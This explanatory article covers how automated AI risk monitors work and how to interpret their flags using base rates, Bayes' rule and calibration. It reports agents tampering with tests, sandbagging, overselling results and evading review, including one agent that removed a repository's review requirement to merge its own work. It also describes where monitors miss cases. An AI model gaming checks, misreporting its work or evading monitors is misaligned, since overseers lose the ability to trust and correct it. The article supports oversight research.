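# Stating uncertainty in automated AI risk flags

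## What an automated AI risk flag is

An automated AI risk flag is a software-generated notice that some AI activity may involve misbehaviour or misuse. Misbehaviour means that an AI system does something its operator or user has not permitted, such as deleting files outside its task. Misuse means that a person uses the system for a harmful purpose, such as writing malware. The flag comes from a detector, which is any automated system that examines AI activity and outputs a judgement of risk. A detector that runs continuously is called a monitor.

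Developers automate this work because there is far more activity than people can read. Much of it comes from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of tools agents used that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The records are also long. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single task in a test of agents' abilities can take between 100 million and a billion tokens (word fragments).

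Many commercial products now include detectors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that the company's coding agent would by default pass each tool call (each action the agent requests) through a classifier on most subscription plans. OpenAI monitors all tool-using activity in the external deployment of its GPT-6 Astra model for misalignment. People still have to interpret the flags. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. When the system flags a possible compliance violation, a reviewer must decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

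### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are fixed rules. A rule reads one kind of event, such as a command or a change to a named file, and outputs yes or no. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the script that ran them. One of its detectors was a rule that flagged the editing or deletion of either file. Rules can also clear activity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, which the agent may use without further checks. Rules take little compute and anyone can see why one fired, but a rule covers only what its writer foresaw, and its output doesn't show why the event occurred.

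A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, then outputs a number for each new text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted small versions of Anthropic's Claude model to spot conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifier reads the model's reply together with the user's request, because a reply full of code words can look harmless on its own. A classifier may miss kinds of harm that its examples do not include. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on safety and permission violations in code. The model missed 59% of such cases before the training and none afterwards, but the trained model missed 86% of cases in which code gamed its own evaluation, which the training did not cover.

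Activation probes read something other than text. As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest version the detector flags a prompt when

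$$\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big) > \tau$$

Here $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$ of a prompt with $n$ tokens, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training, $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the cut-off. A probe adds little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. The best probes matched or beat prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Averaging is a weakness because a short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues did better on long prompts with a design that keeps the highest-scoring tokens instead.

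Developers can also skip the training and give a general-purpose language model written instructions and a transcript, the record of what the agent received, wrote and did. The model replies in text, a program extracts the verdict, and the form of the verdict depends on the prompt. Gabor and colleagues asked for one of three labels: reward hacking (passing the tests without solving the problem), a heuristic solution, or a legitimate attempt. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses a detector that returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a separate forecaster that returns a probability from 0 to 100. A suspicion score of 7 has no fixed relation to how often such cases turn out to be real, but someone can check forecasts of 70 against outcomes to test their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

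Small changes to the prompt can affect the verdict. When Yang and colleagues required the judging model to quote evidence for a verdict of misbehaviour, it missed fewer safety violations but flagged many more harmless answers. The verdict also depends on what the model is shown. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier that its actions are safe. It also removes the tools' output, so if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input does not show whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

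Language models used as judges are better at some questions than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 records of coding agents. Agreement was strong on whether an agent had respected limits on reading files or left its environment intact. It was weaker on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because judging that requires tracking every action across a long log.

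Many working systems run detectors in sequence. Kramár and colleagues set two cut-offs on a probe's score. The system passes everything below the lower one and flags everything above the upper one. Only the cases in between, about 8% in one configuration, go to a prompted language model. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, a flag from the first classifier only triggers a second one that uses more compute. So "the system flagged it" can describe different events, and a count of flags means little without knowing which stage produced them.

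### From activity to finding

For example, a software company might run a monitor to check whether its coding agents tamper with tests, meaning that they change the tests, or the script that runs them, so that faulty work passes. The monitor is a prompted language model that reads one session at a time. A session is all of an agent's work on one task.

In one session, a user asks an agent to repair a function that rounds invoice totals incorrectly. The agent rewrites the function and runs the tests, and one fails. It then changes the expected total in the test file from 19.99 to 20.00 and reruns the tests, which all pass. These events are the activity, and the transcript is a record of them that may be incomplete.

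The monitor reads the transcript and outputs a score, which is the number a detector assigns to a case. Here the score is 8 out of 10. The company's threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case, is 7. Organisations often set thresholds according to how many flags they can handle. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set one so that the classifier would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. A threshold chosen that way picks out the most suspicious-looking cases but doesn't guarantee that any particular share of them are real.

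The score of 8 exceeds the threshold of 7, so the monitor produces a flag, which is an output marking the case as over the threshold. The flag becomes an alert once the system delivers it to a person. Many flags never reach a person. When the classifier in the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

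Review is the step in which a person examines the evidence. The reviewer of the invoice session reads the transcript, the user's request and the history of the test file. The old expected total may have been a mistake that the user asked to have corrected, or the function may still round wrongly and the agent changed the test to hide it. The monitor's score of 8 is consistent with either explanation. After examining the evidence, the reviewer reaches a conclusion about what happened, which is called a finding.

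A finding can be a grade instead of a yes or no. Mohl and colleagues, whose detectors look for flaws in tests of agents' abilities, had people grade transcripts from 0 to 3. A 0 means no evidence of a violation, a 1 means ambiguous evidence, a 2 means a clear violation with no apparent effect on the test's validity, and a 3 means a clear violation that changes the results. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, this scale can record an inconclusive finding. But it combines the strength of the evidence, which separates 1 from 2, with how much the violation matters, which separates 2 from 3.

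### Four statements that are easy to confuse

The sentence "the agent tampered with the tests" in an incident report can stand for any of four claims. The first is that the detector gave a high score, which anyone with the log can confirm. The second is that tampering is probable, which depends on the score, how often the detector errs and how common tampering is. The third is that a reviewer concluded, from the evidence available at the time, that tampering happened. The fourth is that it did happen, which is a claim about the session itself.

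A flag can detect something real and still misclassify the behaviour. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini agent deleted the test script in six cases, which triggered their rule for file changes. The agent's solution was correct in all six, and the researchers attributed the deletions to training that had taught it to clean up after itself. They classed the deletions as undesirable behaviour rather than reward hacking. In another case, a language-model judge marked a legitimate solution as a heuristic one because the code contained an adjustable parameter.

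Reviewers' conclusions can also be wrong, or there may be no clear right answer. Some problems in *EvilGenie* had faulty tests that rejected valid answers. Gabor and colleagues overruled several of the judge's verdicts on these problems, but granted that there was a reasonable argument for nearly all of those verdicts. In the final trial by Mohl and colleagues, the human graders could see the detectors' output while grading, so their agreement with a detector is weaker evidence than agreement from graders who had not seen it.

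The same confusion can affect comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as the company's earlier model Sol. The lower flag count suggests less misbehaviour if the monitor works equally well on both models, but a monitor that missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, or raised fewer false alarms on its work, would produce the same gap.

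### Hits, misses and false alarms

Set what the detector did against what really happened, and each case falls into one of four boxes.

| | Tampering occurred | No tampering occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the session | Hit | False alarm |
| Detector does not flag it | Miss | Correct silence |

Four rates follow from the counts in these boxes:

- Base rate, the share of all examined cases in which the risk is really present: (hits + misses) / all cases.
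- Miss rate, the share of real cases that the detector does not flag: misses / (hits + misses).
- False alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences).
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real: hits / (hits + false alarms).

Engineers often call the miss rate the "false negative rate", the false alarm rate the "false positive rate", and the share of real cases caught "recall". The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, and nobody will ever look at most harmless cases. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. A false alarm rate of 2% therefore does not mean that 2% of flags are false.

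Reducing false alarms usually increases misses, and vice versa. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, which has instructions to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second, more careful stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Yang and colleagues found that, among 22 language models acting as monitors, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

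Miss rates are the harder of the two to measure, because a miss leaves no flag. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include oversteps that nobody noticed. Gabor and colleagues had too many solutions to read, so they spot-checked those that no detector had flagged and assumed that the rest were honest.

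Unlike a real monitor, the invented one has exact figures. It checks 100,000 coding-agent sessions a day, and tampering occurs in 0.2% of them (the base rate). It catches 90% of real cases, so its miss rate is 10%, and it flags 2% of harmless sessions. Both error rates fall between those of the two versions of Anthropic's classifier, so the monitor is respectable by current standards.

A reviewer who receives one of its alerts can make two opposite mistakes. The first is to treat a weak alert as proof. The reviewer sees that the invoice session scored 8 and concludes that the agent cheated, and the company withdraws the agent or blames the user before anyone has opened the test file's history. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, makes this mistake more likely. The second is to dismiss the alert as noise. The last several alerts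 came to nothing, so the reviewer closes this one unread, and a function that overcharges customers goes into use with a test that wrongly passes it. Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many false or trivial alerts, makes this mistake more likely. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the result in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

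## How likely a flagged case is to be real

A reviewer who opens an alert from the software company's monitor will want to know how often such alerts turn out to be real. Working that out takes both the monitor's error rates and the base rate of real cases. The error rates alone aren't enough because they describe how often the monitor flags sessions already known to be real cases or not, and the reviewer knows only that the monitor flagged this session.

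In a day, 200 of the 100,000 sessions involve tampering. The monitor flags 90% of them, which makes 180 real flags. It also flags 2% of the 99,800 harmless sessions, which makes 1,996 false ones. Reviewers receive 2,176 alerts, and the precision is 180 / 2,176, or about 8.3%. The monitor classifies 98% of harmless sessions correctly, but there are so many of them that about eleven in twelve alerts are false.

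### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result and makes it easy to change the assumptions. Let $R$ mean that tampering really occurred, $H$ that the session was harmless, and $F$ that the monitor flagged it. The rule gives one equation for each possibility:

$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F)} \qquad P(H \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(F)}$$

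Dividing the left equation by the right one removes $P(F)$, the share of all sessions that the monitor flags:

$$\frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(H \mid F)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(F \mid H)}$$

Each side is now in odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. The odds after the flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate (the share of real cases that the detector flags) divided by the false alarm rate. For the company's monitor:

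$$\frac{0.002}{0.998} \times \frac{0.90}{0.02} = \frac{1}{499} \times 45 \approx 0.090$$

Odds of 0.090 correspond to a probability of 0.090 / 1.090, again 8.3%. The likelihood ratio of 45 means a flag is 45 times as likely in a session with tampering as in a harmless one. The odds that the agent in a flagged session tampered would be 45 to 1 only if half of all sessions involved tampering.

The same monitor, with the same error rates, gives very different precision at other base rates:

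| Base rate | Odds before the flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1 to 4,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | 8.3% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 48% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 92% |

A flag from this monitor is more likely to be real than false only when the base rate exceeds 1 in 46, or about 2.2%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Intrusion detectors search logs in which nearly every event is harmless, so he concluded that the false alarm rate limits their usefulness more than the share of attacks they catch. The same is true of the company's monitor. Catching every case of tampering would raise its precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving its false alarms and keeping its 90% hit rate would raise precision to 15%.

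Flags with a precision of 8.3% are still useful. A reviewer who read the 2,176 flagged sessions would find 180 cases of tampering, compared with about four expected in the same number of sessions chosen at random. The absence of a flag is also informative, since only 20 of the 97,824 unflagged sessions involve tampering, or about one in 4,900.

A flag also discards information in the score. Suppose that 30% of tampering sessions score 10 out of 10, compared with 0.1% of harmless ones. A score of 10 then has a likelihood ratio of 300, and the probability of tampering is 38%. The remaining flags, including the invoice session with its score of 8, have a likelihood ratio of about 32 and a probability of about 6%. The 8.3% figure is an average over both groups.

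### Adding a second detector

The company could send every flagged session to a second detector, the checker, which is exactly as good as the monitor. How much the checker's agreement raises the chance that a flag is correct depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Their errors may be independent, which means that among harmless sessions a false alarm from the monitor makes one from the checker no more likely, and the same holds for misses among real cases. The checker then flags 162 of the 180 real cases and about 40 of the 1,996 false ones. About 80% of the sessions that both flag are real. In odds form, the likelihood ratios multiply:

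$$\frac{1}{499} \times 45 \times 45 \approx 4.06$$

This has a price. A company that acts only when both agree will miss 38 of the 200 real cases instead of 20.

If the checker instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the monitor, it flags the same 2,176 sessions and the probability that a flagged case is real stays at 8.3%, so the second detector's agreement gives the reviewer no new information.

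Between these extremes, how much a confirmation raises the probability that a flag is real depends on the checker's likelihood ratio on sessions the monitor has already flagged. If the checker confirms 90% of the real flags but also half of the false alarms, that ratio is only 1.8 and the probability rises to 14%. Even if it confirms a tenth of the false alarms, the probability rises to 45%, well short of 80%.

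Two language models that read the same transcript usually fall in this middle ground. Both lack any information the transcript leaves out. For example, if the user asked a colleague to have the invoice total corrected, and the request never reached the agent's session, neither model can take it into account. The models were probably also trained on much of the same text, so an unusual but honest fix may look suspicious to both.

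*BAITBENCH* (2026) provides some direct evidence that AI judges share errors. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers then had people label 31 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. On the 25 cases with clear labels, each judge matched the human label 76% of the time. When the judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases, or 78%. If their errors were independent, two judges who were each right 76% of the time on yes-or-no questions would be right about 91% of the times they agreed. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 78% figure doesn't measure the judges' general accuracy, but it does suggest that the same cases are hard for both judges.

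Agreement between models is less misleading on easier material. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 94% of labels, and their averaged label matched human annotators on 92% of the examples they checked.

Asking one model several times helps even less. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the agent's trajectory (the record of its steps) and the reported outcome, and asked whether the agent had gamed its reward. The model answered three times per trajectory, and the majority verdict flagged 35% of the real cases and 62.5% of the honest ones. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.56, so in this small sample a flagged trajectory was slightly less likely than average to involve reward hacking. Repeating the question can average out random variation in a model's answers, but it can't add evidence that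 is missing from the trajectory.

A second detector is more useful when it reads something different from the first. *BenchShield* identifies several sources besides the transcript. The grading program's code shows which of the agent's attempts could have affected the result, and the outcome record shows whether an attempt reached the reward. For the invoice session, checking the history of the test file and the user's original request would help more than having a second model read the transcript.

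Human review is sometimes less independent than it appears. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the outside investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and the investigators used AI to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000. A reviewer who relies on a model's summary of the record may repeat a detector's mistake when confirming a flag.

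### Where the error rates come from

Measuring a real detector's error rates requires counting its mistakes on a set of cases with known answers, and the results depend heavily on which cases the set includes.

Yang and colleagues built AutoMonitor-Bench from 1,505 pairs. Each pair has one task with one response that shows misbehavior and one that doesn't, so a monitor can't score well by learning which tasks look risky. To collect cases of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, they added temptations to the prompts. One prompt promised a bonus for finishing that day, and another stated that the system would accept the model's own report on whether its tests had passed. Two experts had to agree before a response counted as gaming.

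Pairing makes the comparison fair, but it fixes the base rate of misbehaviour at 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 15% of the misbehaviour and flagged 36% of the harmless responses, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. On the benchmark, 70% of its flags would be right, but at the company's base rate of 0.2%, only 0.5% would be. It did worse on specification gaming, the category closest to test tampering, where it missed 21% of the misbehaviour and flagged 55% of the harmless responses. The false alarm rate might well be lower on ordinary work, because these harmless responses answered prompts that contained a temptation to cheat.

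A detector's false alarm rate depends on which harmless cases it sees, because some look more suspicious than others. An agent that tried honestly and failed may leave a record full of odd workarounds, while an honest success usually looks clean. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore reports false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes. A company whose agents fail often would need the rate for honest failures, because an average taken mostly over successes would understate how often its monitor raises false alarms.

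MALT uses longer and more realistic transcripts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, collected 10,919 of them from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. They include 103 runs in which a model, without prompting, tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. METR found these runs through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and people then reviewed each one. For another 1,505 runs, METR prompted models to show behaviour such as sabotage or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), then had a language model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning traces.

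METR's best prompted monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the real cases. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, that the natural ones lack variety, and that some sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript.

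Labeling errors can make a detector look less accurate than it is. METR reviewed 1,014 of the benign runs by hand and presumed that another 8,229 were benign, with 6% of those presumed labels expected to be wrong. A perfect detector tested on the presumed group could therefore appear to have a 6% false alarm rate, because it would flag the cases METR had missed. METR avoided this problem by reporting results only for the reviewed runs.

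Detectors trained for a particular form of cheating do better. In *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on shortcuts that models take while writing code, the strongest detector caught 98% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. Another, MultiMax, caught 92% overall but only 71% in tasks where the agent could edit the tests.

The table applies Bayes' rule to these error rates, first at the 50% base rate of a paired benchmark and then at the company's 0.2%.

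| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 50% | Precision at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AutoMonitor-Bench | 36% | 32% | 2.0 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoMonitor-Bench | 15% | 36% | 2.4 | 70% | 0.5% |
| Best prompted monitors, MALT | 10–20% | 5% | 16–18 | 94–95% | 3.1–3.5% |
| The company's invented monitor | 10% | 2% | 45 | 98% | 8.3% |
| Strongest detector in *hacktrace* | 2% | 1% | 98 | 99% | 16% |

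The rows show that high precision on a balanced test set is weak evidence of high precision in use. They don't rank the detectors, because each ran on different cases.

An error rate also depends on the unit being counted, so a team that counts flagged sessions can't use a false alarm rate measured on single actions. The two-stage classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code flags 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, but an agent may make a hundred calls in a session. If errors on different calls were independent, about 33% of harmless sessions of that length would contain at least one false alarm.

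### Estimating the base rate from flags

Nobody can observe the base rate directly without reviewing everything. If the error rates are known, though, the number of flags carries information about it. Let $q$ be the flagged share of all sessions, $p$ the base rate, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Flags come from real cases and from harmless ones:

$$q = hp + f(1-p) \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

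The company's monitor flags 2,176 of 100,000 sessions, or 2.176%. With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%:

$$p = \frac{0.02176 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.002$$

This recovers the true base rate of 0.2% only because the inputs are exact. If the false alarm rate were 1.5%, the same 2,176 flags would imply a base rate of about 0.76%, and 32% of the flags would be real instead of 8.3%. If someone estimated the false alarm rate at 2.2%, the formula would give a negative base rate. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in their expected number can exceed the number of real cases flagged.

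That precision is hard to reach. If the company tested the monitor on 1,000 sessions known to be harmless, random variation alone would leave a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either side of 2%. With 10,000 sessions, the margin would still be about 0.27 points, wide enough to be compatible with any base rate from zero to 0.5%.

Reviewing a random sample of flags is usually a better way to learn the precision. If reviewers examined 200 of the day's alerts, they would expect to find about 17 real ones, and they wouldn't need to know the base rate or the false alarm rate. Their verdicts would have to be reliable, which is difficult when competent people dispute the labels. This method also doesn't count missed cases. Only 20 cases lie among the nearly 98,000 unflagged sessions, so a random sample of 1,000 of those sessions would have about an 80% chance of containing no tampering.

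Published counts of misbehaviour have the same limits. In August 2026, researchers reported on 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and their own internal use. They looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which it claims more success than the evidence supports. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of sessions in the public dataset, and severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. In one case, an agent removed the review requirement on a code repository, merged its own unreviewed work and then restored the requirement.

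The judge was a language model, Claude Opus 5, using a detailed rubric for each behaviour. The researchers ran the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases the judge had marked as severe, compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand, and rewrote the rubrics. After several rounds, they added GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier. For each severe case, it wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

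These checks were more careful than those behind most such counts, and they mainly targeted false alarms among the severe cases. They should have reduced those false alarms, but they don't give a false alarm rate or a miss rate. The researchers found it hard to catch agents that misled by omission, because that requires checking a whole transcript for something missing. The verifier came from a different company than the judge but used the same record.

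The 1.9% is the share of sessions flagged, and estimating the true rate of severe cases from it requires error rates that nobody has measured. If the judge and verifier together caught 80% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other sessions, the true rate would be about 1.8%. If they wrongly flagged 1.5% instead, it would be 0.5%. If they raised no false alarms but caught only half the severe cases, it would be 3.8%.

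The true rate also would not carry over to another organisation. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules that agents could break. METR similarly warns that the share of MALT transcripts with a given label reflects how METR searched for them, not how often the behaviour occurs.

### Why a flag alone is not a finding

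The arithmetic supports a general argument about what a reviewer may conclude from a flag before looking at any other evidence. It has four premises:

1. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is real by the detector's likelihood ratio.
2. Before the flag those odds are low, because most of the activity that detectors examine is harmless.
3. The likelihood ratios of current detectors are too small to turn such low odds into a high probability.
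4. A finding about a particular case requires a high probability.

A flag alone therefore doesn't justify a finding. The premise about multiplying odds is Bayes' rule and isn't open to dispute. The premises about low odds and weak detectors are empirical and could be false for a particular risk or product. The probability required for a finding is a matter of standards. An organisation that required only that tampering be more likely than not could accept this monitor's flags once the base rate passed 2.2%, though few would discipline someone on that basis.

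A flag prompts a review, which adds evidence about the particular case. Suppose the reviewer of the invoice session finds that nobody asked for the expected total to change and that the function still rounds incorrectly. If that combination is 100 times as probable in flagged sessions with tampering as in flagged sessions without it, the odds of tampering rise from 0.09 to about 9, and the probability rises from 8.3% to 90%.

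A flag's precision depends on a base rate that nobody knows, so a critic has no more basis for claiming 8% than a defender has for claiming 95%. The base rate also changes with the definition of a real case. *Hacking or Just Failing?* counts every attempted exploit as real, but also reports results that count only the successful ones.

Not knowing the base rate doesn't justify treating a flag as proof. With a likelihood ratio of 45, the probability of tampering after a flag is 95% only if about 30% of all sessions involve tampering. Anyone who reports a finding based on the flag is assuming a base rate of about that size, and can be asked to justify it. That is hard to do when the monitor flags only 2.2% of sessions, because the base rate could then be 30% only if the monitor missed more than nine in ten real cases, and its likelihood ratio would no longer be 45.

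The cases that reach a person aren't a random sample. Earlier filters have often removed most of the harmless ones, so the base rate for all activity is the wrong place to start. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents with a layered pipeline that leaves about thirty summaries a week for people to read. The share of real cases among those thirty could be far higher than among all sessions.

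When the checker examines only sessions that the monitor has flagged, its base rate is 8.3%, which is why an independent flag from it can raise the probability that a case is real to 80%. It is easy to count the monitor's flag twice by starting from 8.3% and then applying the monitor's likelihood ratio again. It is also easy to assume, wrongly, that a detector keeps its usual error rates on a preselected group, where the easy harmless cases are gone and the confusing ones remain.

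Preselecting sessions raises precision only if it uses information that the detector didn't. Suppose that agents edit test files in only 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions, and that all 200 cases of tampering and all 1,996 false alarms fall among them. The base rate in this group is 4%, twenty times the rate across all sessions. But the monitor flags 1,996 of the group's 4,800 harmless sessions, a false alarm rate of 42%, so its likelihood ratio drops from 45 to about 2.2. The precision is still 8.3%, because the monitor flags the same sessions as before.

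An organisation can measure how often its own pipeline flags real cases by reviewing the output. If 90% of the summaries that reached reviewers in past months described real cases, a reviewer may reasonably start with 90% confidence that the next one does too, provided that the models, the detectors and the mix of work haven't changed much. That confidence would rest on past reviews as well as the new flag.

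Better detectors might eventually remove the problem. They have improved, and the strongest one in *hacktrace* has a precision of 16%, double the 8% of the company's monitor. The problem has already gone for some narrow questions, such as whether a test file was deleted, which a simple rule can establish almost beyond doubt. Such a rule can't establish the motive, as Gabor and colleagues found when Gemini deleted test scripts after solving the tasks correctly.

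Detectors that make broader judgements are still far from accurate enough for a flag to have a 95% probability of being real. At a base rate of 0.2%, that requires a likelihood ratio of about 9,500. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to raise no more than one false alarm in every 9,500 harmless sessions, roughly a hundredth of the 1% rate in *hacktrace*. If misbehaviour becomes rarer as models improve, the required likelihood ratio will rise in proportion.

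Showing that a detector had reached this level would also be hard. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was low enough, a team would have to run the detector on about 28,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. The labels on those sessions would need to be more accurate than the detector. An independent annotator who checked 305 labelled trajectories in *hacktrace* disagreed with nine of the labels (3%), five of them for edits to the test file that the annotator didn't regard as shortcuts. The sample was chosen to cover every category, so 3% isn't the error rate for the whole collection, but a label error rate anywhere near that would hide a false alarm rate of one in 9,500.

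A likelihood ratio measured on one model may no longer hold once a developer switches its agents to another. Help Net Security notes that the monitor keeps judging the new model by rules written for the old one until someone updates them.

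## When a detector's score can be read as a probability

The invoice session scored 8 out of 10, but the probability that its agent had tampered with the test was only about 6%. Readers are more likely to misread a score when a detector outputs 0.8 or "80%", because it looks like a probability even if no one has compared it with outcomes.

A reviewer can take a score at face value only if the detector is calibrated. Among all the cases that receive a score of $s$, a share $s$ must turn out to be real:

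$$P(R \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s$$

Calibration describes groups of cases, so one harmless session that scored 0.8 is no evidence against it, since a fifth of such sessions should be harmless. It also applies to a particular mix of cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, stress that calibration isn't a built-in property of a judge model, and that the same model can be calibrated on one task and badly miscalibrated on the next.

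Many studies instead measure whether a detector's confidence in its own verdict matches how often the verdict is right. For a yes-or-no verdict, that confidence never falls below 50%. A detector that is 95% confident a session is harmless gives tampering a 5% probability.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose that people review 100 sessions, picked to include plenty of real cases, and compare their findings with the probabilities that a detector gave.

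| Stated probability of tampering | Sessions | Real cases | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point is on the diagonal, and the other two fall below that line because the detector overstated the chance of tampering.

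Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts $n$ cases into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed share}_b - \text{mean stated probability}_b\,\big|$$

For the table this is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, so the stated probabilities are off by 10 percentage points on average.

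The measured calibration error depends on where the bins begin and end. For example, a detector might give 50 sessions a probability of 62% when 72% of them are real cases, and another 50 a probability of 68% when 58% are. A single bin from 60% to 70% has a mean stated probability of 65% and an observed share of 65%, so the error is zero. Two narrower bins, one for each group, would give an error of 10 points.

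The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a real case and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A session scored at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the risk is real and 0.81 if the session is harmless. The 100 sessions in the table have a Brier score of 0.17, and lower is better. Exaggerating a probability worsens the expected score under this rule. If the true chance is 70%, stating 0.7 gives an expected 0.21 and stating 0.9 gives 0.25.

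A useless detector can still have a low ECE. In the example, 24 of the 100 sessions are real, so a detector that gave every session 0.24 would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help a reviewer choose which sessions to open. Its Brier score would be 0.182, worse than the original detector's 0.17. Replacing the original detector's three values with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would also bring its ECE to zero, and would improve its Brier score to 0.144.

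For a rare risk, an ECE or Brier score means little without a comparison. At the company's base rate of 0.2%, a detector that gave every session a probability of zero would miss every real case but still have an ECE and a Brier score of only 0.002.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

AUROC, the chance that a real case scores higher than a harmless one, depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every session with tampering 0.99 and every harmless session 0.90 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, even though it rated each harmless session as 90% likely to be tampering. As Afrin and Shihab set out formally, any transformation that keeps the scores in order leaves AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC can't show that the probabilities are right.

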